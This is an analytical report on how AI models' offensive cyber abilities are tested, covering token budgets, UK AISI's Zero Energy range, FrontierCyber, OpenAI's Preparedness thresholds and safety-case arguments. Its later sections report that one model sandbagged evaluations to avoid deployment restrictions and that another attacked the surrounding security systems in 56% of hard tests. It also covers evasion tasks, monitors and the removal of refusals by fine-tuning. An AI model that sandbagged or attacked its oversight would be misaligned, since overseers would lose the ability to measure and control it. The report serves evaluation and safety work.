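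Many InterCode tasks are short, which probably mattered as well, because an agent that can solve a short task usually does so before it has used many tokens. This doesn't explain why more tokens didn't help model E on Cybench, where it failed about nine in ten attempts.

The best explanation is that E and F could not make use of long attempts. UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested this more directly by running older and newer models on the same tasks with larger token budgets. Both groups improved, but the newer models gained more and kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. UK AISI says that many earlier models had levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of their progress, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Model E had similar trouble, as it kept following plans that had already failed.

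US AISI's 2024 results on Cybench fit this explanation, since o1 kept improving after the older models had begun to level off. All the models had the same tasks and limits, so neither could explain the difference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, found a plateau in every release period it covered, but the largest useful token budget grew over time.

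McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on UK AISI's short tasks, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. This seems to conflict with the other results, but an older model could count as still improving and yet gain far less than a newer one, because the threshold is as low as the one they used on The Last Ones. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, a model needs only two more successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens to meet it.

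The scaffold may also have contributed to the gain. UK AISI used compaction, which lets an agent continue past its context window. Without it, an agent may get little benefit from millions of extra tokens. UK AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold, but the older and newer models used the same type, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Testers could settle the question for E and F by running them on Cybench alongside a recent model, with compaction and up to 50 million tokens for each.

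Irregular proposes that testers choose a limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish. It falls as a larger budget allows more successes, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. With UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens on the short tasks, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

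The token budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can still be too small to show what a model can do. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the smaller limit and 167 million with the larger one. An attacker who can retry would then do better with the smaller limit, provided that each task has some chance of success within 2 million tokens. On The Last Ones, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens, so repeated short attempts would have produced only partial attacks.

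## Zero Energy: a simulated network with no planted weakness

Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range so far, has no planted chain of weaknesses like the one in The Last Ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models reached the goal without human help in every run they completed. However, a configuration error gave the agents more access than UK AISI had intended, so the result is much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one.

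### The network and the goal

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it. According to Help Net Security, the security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The abstract of UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the network "threat-modelled", which means the designers considered likely attacks when they chose its defences.

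The network has separate systems of accounts and machines for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which detects and blocks malicious activity on individual machines.

The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network but has no login details for it. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. To prove it has done so, the agent must recover the flag, which is the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. UK AISI gave the agents this objective and no hints.

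The makers of a CTF task can run their own solution to confirm that the task is possible. UK AISI planted no route through Zero Energy and knew of none, so if every model had failed, it might have been because no route existed. The Astra models succeeded, which showed that a route existed and makes the failure of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more informative.

After the incident in July, UK AISI kept the internet off during these runs so agents could not leave material online for later ones to find. The institute also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which would still apply to users of the public versions. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates don't show how often an attacker could keep a public model working on an intrusion for many hours.

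### Results, time and tokens

| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the success rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not calculated | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the agent. If the run were counted as a failure, the success rate would be 92%, with an interval from 62% to nearly 100%.

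The two Astra models no longer differ in success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of its predecessor's time and about two fifths of the money. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. It had also kept raising its forecasts of cyber ability during the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*, but progress still outpaced them.

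GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, which works out at about $2.30 per million. Help Net Security gives no token count for GPT-6 Astra, but at the same price its median run would have used about 187 million. Both models would then have used 4 to 5 million tokens an hour, which makes the estimate plausible.

Under the earlier ranges' 100-million-token limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have solved Zero Energy in at least half of its runs. If the estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least about half of its runs, and a reader might have concluded that that model lacked the skill.

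Help Net Security doesn't say how many tokens UK AISI allowed on Zero Energy. Any limit must have been at least 73.1 million, since half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used that many or more. The exact limit matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have run out of tokens while following a route that would have worked.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had twelve attempts, like the other models, failing all of them would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. But even three failures in three attempts would set it apart from GPT-6.2 Astra, because a model with a 74% success rate would do that less than 2% of the time.

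### The unintended starting position

UK AISI meant the agent to start outside the protected part of the network and take over some exposed machines first. A mistake in the router's configuration instead let the agent reach protected internal services directly from the Kali machine, though it still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute describing this as a position of "assumed compromise", a term security testers use when they assume an intruder is already inside.

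The intended attack had two stages:

chance of the whole attack = chance of getting in × chance of reaching the goal once inside

The runs measured only the second factor, which was close to 100% for the Astra models, and gave almost no information about the first. An agent that got in from outside in 20% of attempts would complete the whole attack about 20% of the time, even with a perfect record on Zero Energy.

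The error may also have removed obstacles deeper in the network. An intruder who takes over one office computer can't always reach the servers that manage everyone's accounts, but in this test the agents could reach such servers without first taking over another machine. This weakens any claim that the models can cross the barriers inside a properly divided network.

Despite the error, the test still shows that both Astra models could start without an account, overcome the remaining controls and take over the research machines. Nobody had planted a weakness for them. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also sound if that model faced the same misconfigured network. Agents on the earlier ranges also start with network access, so the accidental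 starting position does not make Zero Energy easier than The Last Ones.

The router mistake allowed the agents to bypass defences that UK AISI wanted to test. Real networks contain mistakes too, so this one arguably makes the test more realistic, but an accidental weakness in one simulation doesn't show how often an agent would find one elsewhere.

Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. UK AISI could compare results from the two to see how much of the difficulty comes from getting into the network. A failure from outside will be hard to interpret at first, because nobody knows whether a route exists from there.

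### How the other conditions affect the result

The table shows the likely effect of each condition on the success rate, compared with a real attack on a similar company.

| Condition | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No security team | Raises it | Nobody could notice the agent and cut off its access |
| Some Windows protections off | Raises it | Fewer barriers around passwords and other secrets |
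| Updates from before September 2026 | Raises it | Flaws that later updates fixed were still present |
| Narrow goal | Raises it | The agent didn't have to find and remove data or keep its access |
| Small network with no cloud services, users or old systems | Unclear | Fewer machines to search, but also fewer possible mistakes to exploit |
| Internet off | Lowers it | The agent couldn't download tools or look up documentation |
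| No human guidance | Lowers it | An experienced attacker could steer the agent away from dead ends |
| Scaffold and budget that could be better | Lowers it | The agent might work faster or recover from more failures |

UK AISI turned off the Windows protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. These protections help isolate passwords from the rest of the system, and the agent's goal was a form of password, so leaving them on might have blocked some of the agent's routes to it. Running old updates is less unrealistic, since many organisations install updates late.

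The effect of the network's small size is harder to judge. Help Net Security quotes UK AISI as saying that most organisations rely on cloud identity providers, managed services and cloud-based security tools. These would give an attacker new targets but also new defences to overcome. Real companies also have forgotten machines and staff who make mistakes, which Zero Energy lacks. A larger network could therefore be easier to enter but take longer to search.

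The Astra models solved every completed run, so a better scaffold could hardly have raised their success rates. It might have made their attacks faster or cheaper, and it could have let GPT-5.6 Sol succeed instead of fail. UK AISI believes the models are probably more capable than it has shown. It did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

The lack of defenders is the most important of these conditions, apart from the starting position. The range had automated endpoint protection, which did not prevent the attacks, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or responded to them. In a real company, the longer an intrusion takes, the more time a security team has to discover it. If the team has a fixed chance h of finding and stopping the agent in each hour, then

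chance of remaining undetected for t hours = (1 − h)^t

If h were 5%, an agent would have about a 45% chance of staying undetected for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours, but only 11% for GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours. Two models with perfect scores on an undefended network could therefore have very different chances on a defended one. The real chance of detection also depends on what the agent does, since one noisy action could reveal it in the first hour, while a careful agent might stay hidden for weeks.

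### FrontierCyber: real systems instead of a simulated company

Irregular, the company that worked with UK AISI on token budgets, also tests models without planting flaws. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built on real systems, including phones, databases, networks and widely used software. Each challenge specifies the system, the objective and the agent's starting conditions, such as its tools, access and token budget. The objective might be to read a protected file or a private message, and a hidden flag becomes available only when the agent succeeds. The systems keep their normal defences where the test setup allows.

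Some challenges use an older version of a program with a known flaw, but the agent still has to work out how to exploit it. Irregular labels these separately from challenges on current versions because they test a different ability.

The challenges have no known solution, so Irregular has to predict how hard each one is. It bases the prediction on features such as the system's complexity, how closely security researchers have already examined the system and how much access the agent has at the start. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and reviews the predictions after the runs. It also records partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without reaching the objective.

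The benchmark's difficulty changes as companies fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore compares models only when they are tested at the same time and on the same "snapshot", a fixed version of the benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results from one snapshot.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
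| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. The router error can't have affected this result, which supports the Zero Energy finding that the newer model is much better at attacks when no weakness has been planted.

The difficulty levels are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The predicted levels evidently missed much of what makes a challenge difficult for these models, so solving a Hard challenge isn't necessarily more impressive than solving a Medium one.

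The zero on Elite challenges limits the evidence of danger, but it may come from few tasks. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 solutions imply that at least 195 of the 226 challenges were below Elite level, leaving at most 31 Elite ones. A model that failed all 31 could still have a true solve rate of up to about 9% on such challenges.

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. UK AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, but the two findings are compatible because Zero Energy was missing updates and had some protections switched off, and its many connected machines gave the agents more than one place to look for a weakness. Some of FrontierCyber's targets also had weaker defences than usual. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke into a common browser's software, but Irregular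 had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such an attack.

Irregular also ran a set of 22 short tasks, some of which test whether a model can avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time in this evasion category, and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. In the other two categories, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% and 85%. With so few tasks, a modest improvement in evasion could have gone unnoticed. Still, the large gain on Zero Energy may not carry over fully to a network with an alert security team. Irregular plans to add challenges in which the agent has to avoid setting off alarms.

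### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He called the result a significant step up. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC often sees.

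Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The NCSC's main argument is that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real company networks. A model that can take over a well-protected network should be able to take over some weaker ones. This is a reasonable inference about what happens after an intruder gets in, but it doesn't show that a model could do everything on its own, because the runs did not test initial access. An attacker who already has access through a stolen password would not need the model for that step.

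Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, since UK AISI's work suggests that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards, so the test conditions would then be closer to a real attacker's. The date is uncertain because UK AISI cautioned, in its earlier study of open models, that the gap it had measured did not predict whether these models would match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

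The NCSC's advice covers both the parts of an attack that Zero Energy tested and those it left out. It advises organisations to remove unnecessary internet connections, which makes it harder to get in, and to monitor their systems continuously so that they can isolate an intruder. Haigh also recommends installing security updates within hours and taking systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. He acknowledges that none of this is new but considers it more urgent. According to Help Net Security, he also advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

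## From a test score to a safety claim

Developers often use a low score on a hacking test as evidence that a model is safe to release. OpenAI did so when it rated o1's cybersecurity risk "Low" after tests capped at 60 rounds. Inferring risk from a score requires assumptions about the test, which developers have often left unstated.

### The inability argument

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers set out their assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains, they develop it from the start of a project and maintain it until they retire the system.

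In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI drafted such a case for hacking ability. They used an inability argument, which claims that the system can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that this should hold even if the system tries to cause harm. A developer who can't claim inability has to argue something else, such as control (the safeguards would stop the system) or trustworthiness (the system could do harm but consistently won't).

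In their worked example, the harm is that a model lets someone with technical skills but no security expertise work at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice when attacking critical national infrastructure. Two sets of CTF tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them, stand in for the real attack. If the model can't raise the non-expert to an apprentice's level on these tasks, and the testers tried hard enough to bring out its ability, the developer may conclude that it doesn't enable this harm.

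The argument has five premises. Goemans and colleagues don't list the margin as a separate claim, but they rely on one when they recommend conservative thresholds.

| Premise | What the developer has to show | Test settings that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is specified | Who attacks what, and how | Starting position, human help |
| The tasks cover the harm | An agent able to cause the harm would pass the tests | Choice of tasks, presence of defenders |
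| The model fails the tasks | Its score is really below the danger threshold | Round cap, number of attempts, broken tasks, grading |
| Elicitation was strong enough | More effort would not have changed the result | Scaffold, tools, token budget, further training |
| A margin covers later improvement | The score is far enough below the threshold | Where the threshold lies, date of the test |

Specifying the harm includes stating where the attacker starts. If an agent fails to break into a network from outside, that is little evidence of whether it could help a criminal who has already bought a password. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so a developer may need a government's help to list the relevant harms. Nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.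 They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response, and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

One proposal is to test the harms that require the least skill, since a model that can't enable these is unlikely to enable worse ones. This assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. OpenAI's o1-preview did better on professional CTF tasks than on collegiate ones in September 2024, so failure at the easier level doesn't always rule out success at the harder one.

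A developer also has a commercial reason to choose tasks its model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the selection. The danger threshold needs evidence too, ideally from testing non-experts and apprentices on the same tasks with only internet search to help them.

The score can be too low for reasons covered in earlier sections, such as a tool-use cap that ends a slow attempt before it succeeds. False solves raise the score and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

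The effort required for elicitation depends on the attacker. If the attacker is sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, the scaffold and the model's training until further work brings little gain. Testers must also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did it on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In some cases, the model's reasoning included references to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo's finding concerns questions rather than hacking tasks, but testers can no longer dismiss the possibility of sandbagging.

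The margin has to cover what other people may do with the same model later. Attackers may have a better scaffold that they keep private, and a government may have training data on software flaws that is unavailable to the developer. The margin matters most for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't take it back.

A margin also doesn't carry over to the next model. OpenAI's CTF score nearly tripled in the three months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a conclusion about a company's current models can quickly go out of date.

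The five premises have to hold together, so modest doubts about each add up. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as simply true or false but suggest that later work assign probabilities to them. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, then

chance that all five hold = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

A model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so the other 41% is not the chance that the model is dangerous.

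### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides which models need safeguards. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two cybersecurity thresholds, and a model can reach the Critical one in either of two ways.

| | High | Critical |
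|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations | With tools, the model develops working attacks on unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention; or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
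| Required response | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be enough |

A High rating also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally, because a model that is good at hacking might get around the company's monitoring.

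When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it said its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards. This is an inability argument for all of the company's models.

The definitions don't quantify words such as "reasonably hardened" and "many", so two experts could agree on every test score and still disagree about the level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. It adds that the framework contains little about the tests, so readers have to consult the system cards to learn about them.

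### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to cross the threshold soon. By December, the company was planning and testing as though every new model might reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out.

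The decision relied on what OpenAI calls canary thresholds, test results that serve as warning signs. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, carrying out a whole attack and operating consistently. It matched a test to each skill.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF tasks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | About the same as GPT-5.3-Codex | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
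| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber ranges | Whole attacks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI requires excellent results on all three tests for a model to count as High, but a model that passes all three may still be below High. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it judged the model not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

The difference in consistency was only about three attempts, because OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, for a total of 102 attempts. If the threshold lies between 87% and 90%, chance could easily have put the two models on opposite sides of it. The gap on the ranges is wider, but a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so an agent with a 10% chance per trial would pass 81% of the time. Giving the model many chances is sensible for ruling out danger, but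 a pass is weak evidence that the model can attack reliably.

Irregular tested the same model with a generous limit of 1,000 turns per challenge and made the agent resume when it gave up. It succeeded in 86% of runs on network attacks, 72% on vulnerability research and 53% on evasion. GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53% in the same categories with a different scaffold. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that require planning and recovery from errors. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture", which fits these mixed results better than a claim that the model had reached High.

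### What the tests have to prove under a precautionary rule

If OpenAI had waited for proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, every weakness in the tests would have favoured release without the extra safeguards. Under the precautionary rule, the company applies them unless the tests rule High out. Suppose that p is the chance that the model has High ability, M is the cost of releasing such a model without safeguards, and R is the cost of restricting a model that didn't need it. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, applying them is worthwhile when

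p × M > (1 − p) × R

If M is 19 times as large as R, this is true whenever p is above 5%. Evidence that leaves a 10% chance of High ability would then justify treating the model as High, even though it is far too weak to establish that the model is High.

OpenAI can still clear a dangerous model by mistake, because the precaution applies only if the model passes all three tests. Suppose a model with High ability has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. It would pass all three only 73% of the time, so OpenAI would wrongly rule out High ability in the other 27% of cases if it relied on the test results alone. A tight round cap or a poor scaffold on any one test would raise that figure. OpenAI also considers other evidence before it decides, which may help it catch some of these mistakes.

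One safeguard against such mistakes is to treat doubtful results as evidence that the model is capable. OpenAI explains in the biology section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card that it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This avoids mistaking a refusal for an inability, though it could overstate the abilities of a model that often refuses.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

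The same reasoning appears one level higher in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. Before settling the question, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training.

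On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold. This claim needed different evidence from a claim of inability, which fails if the testers missed something. One working attack on a real, well-protected system proves that the model can carry out that attack, whatever the cap.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to build attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. In this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system.

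These results make it hard to argue that Astra is incapable of serious attacks. It is less clear whether Astra can succeed against "many" hardened systems, as the Critical definition requires. OpenAI's announcement describes two expert-led cases and gives no success rate across a range of targets. Astra had no success against Irregular's hardest real systems, although it succeeded 59% of the time on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts may have used targets, tools or budgets that suited the model better than Irregular's did. The Critical designation is reasonable given what the model did, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement how far the model exceeds the threshold.

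Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, it needed control and trustworthiness arguments to justify the release. It reported that Astra refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and that monitors could stop unauthorised actions. It also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. This kind of argument requires demanding tests of the safeguards, because a result of zero successful attacks is misleading if the testers missed one that the safeguards would not stop.

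### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

An inability claim depends heavily on the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score in an ordinary test and its score after a determined effort to raise it. OpenAI tried to measure this gap before it released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and modify. For that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of the attacker.

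They assumed this attacker had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and then trained it on 264 CTF tasks, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, which reward successful attempts. The model had a command line, security tools and a web browser. They blocked sites with published solutions to stop it from looking up answers, and they found no cheating with the browser. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept the professional CTF tasks for the final test.

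The trained model did slightly better on professional tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five cyber ranges, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Training on example solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues give plausible reasons. The original model had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It failed mostly because it used its time and tools poorly or gave up too soon, and its original training had already covered such general skills extensively.

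They also estimated what repeated attempts could add. Ordinary pass@k calculations assume independent attempts, but an agent may make the same mistake each time. They therefore fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success per attempt and α describes how much new attempts help. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones, so an agent with a 10% chance per attempt would reach 65% instead of nearly 100%. The fitted curve suggested that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional tasks. An attacker searching a private copy of a program could afford that, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

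This is much better evidence for an inability claim than an ordinary capped test, because OpenAI used some of its best training methods on the problem. It still doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was fairly small, with no examples of unknown flaws in real software, and that they used simple scaffolds. Scores of zero on the ranges before and after training could also hide partial progress. Their comparison with o3 shows that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 was below High, a judgment OpenAI based partly on o3's own failures on the ranges.

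### What an attacker can add for $36

Wei and colleagues instead studied the gap with an attacker who has very little computing power, and compared five ways to use the attacker's eight hours of chip time. If their gain of more than 40% is relative to the 58% baseline, the success rate rises above 81%.

| Method | What the attacker does | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Starts the task again after each failure | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds in eight hours |
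| More rounds | Lets each attempt run longer | 2.5 hours to reach 40 rounds, after which success stopped rising |
| Prompt rewriting | Has the model revise its instructions after each failure | Up to 15 rewrites in eight hours |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful attempts | 7.1 hours, including tests |
| Workflow rewriting | Has the model redesign its scaffold | About 2 hours per redesign |

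The model improved on new tasks after training on only 33 of its own successes. Longer training made its answers less varied, which reduced the benefit of trying again.

Part of the gain of more than 40% comes from a change of measure. The 58% is the success rate of a single attempt, while for the best result a task counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. An attacker who can retry does have this advantage, but one who gets a single chance has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues found that a small amount of computing power brings less improvement in that case.

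The same point helps explain why a small effort gained so much here and a large one gained so little with gpt-oss. OpenAI scored its CTF tests at pass@12, so the baseline already included much of the benefit of retrying. Its professional tasks were also harder, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, unlike the older programming model that Wei and colleagues used. But OpenAI didn't report trying prompt rewriting, the most effective of the five methods. A developer therefore can't simply add either gain to another model's score, and has to measure the gain for the model and test in question.

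### Help for human attackers

An agent working alone may fail an attack that it could help a person complete. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, commissioned by UK AISI, in which a team at RAND measured this help directly. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

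Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with starting than with finishing. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, so the trial measured how much models with safeguards helped, while an inability claim concerns models without safeguards.

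A result that isn't significant also doesn't show that AI gave no help. If each group had 39 novices, and 20% completed the easiest attack without AI and 38% with it, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed an effect that would matter a great deal across thousands of would-be attackers.

A follow-up published in June 2026 removed any reassurance the trial had given. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, compared with the eight hours given to the human participants, and for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

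The newer models and the change from chatbot to agent both contributed, and the comparison can't separate them. In one case, a model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Even so, what novices did with a chatbot had poorly predicted what they could soon do with an agent. Goemans and colleagues had anticipated this problem when they recommended testing agents as well as people.

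For skilled attackers, though, autonomous tests can understate how much a model helps. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, yet Irregular judged that it gave moderately skilled operators a notable boost and helped experts with narrow tasks. This is an expert judgment, not a measured effect, but it matters because Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to work at a larger scale. RAND's trial focused on less skilled people. To support an inability claim about experts, a developer would need to measure how much more an expert team can do with the model in a fixed time.

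### What a capped test can support

There is a good practical case for capped tests. OpenAI argues that frequent releases require tests that are quick to repeat, with occasional deeper studies to check them. If every model has the same tasks and limits, a developer can see when a new model is better than earlier ones. A genuine success is informative under any cap and more impressive under a tight one.

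Cost is a weaker argument against extensive testing when a company is deciding whether to release a major model. At about $10 per attempt, the average in UK AISI's large-budget tests on short tasks, 100 tasks with twelve attempts each would cost $12,000. That is affordable for a company that assumes its attackers might spend a million dollars or more. Reading transcripts and repairing broken tasks may well cost more than the tokens.

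Critics such as Wei and colleagues are right that a low score under a cap can't establish inability by itself, because it says nothing about what a modest further effort would add. But the gap isn't always large, as the gpt-oss study showed. A low score becomes useful evidence when the developer has measured the gap on a similar model and the same tasks. It could then use the capped test as a screen and investigate further whenever

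capped score + measured gap ≥ danger threshold

If the threshold were 50% and the measured gap were 15 points, a model that scored 20% would pass the screen and one that scored 40% would need a full investigation. Evaluators need to remeasure the gap regularly because newer models have gained more from large budgets than older ones did. The screen also covers only the harms that the tasks represent, so a model could pass on its CTF score and still give an expert a great deal of help.
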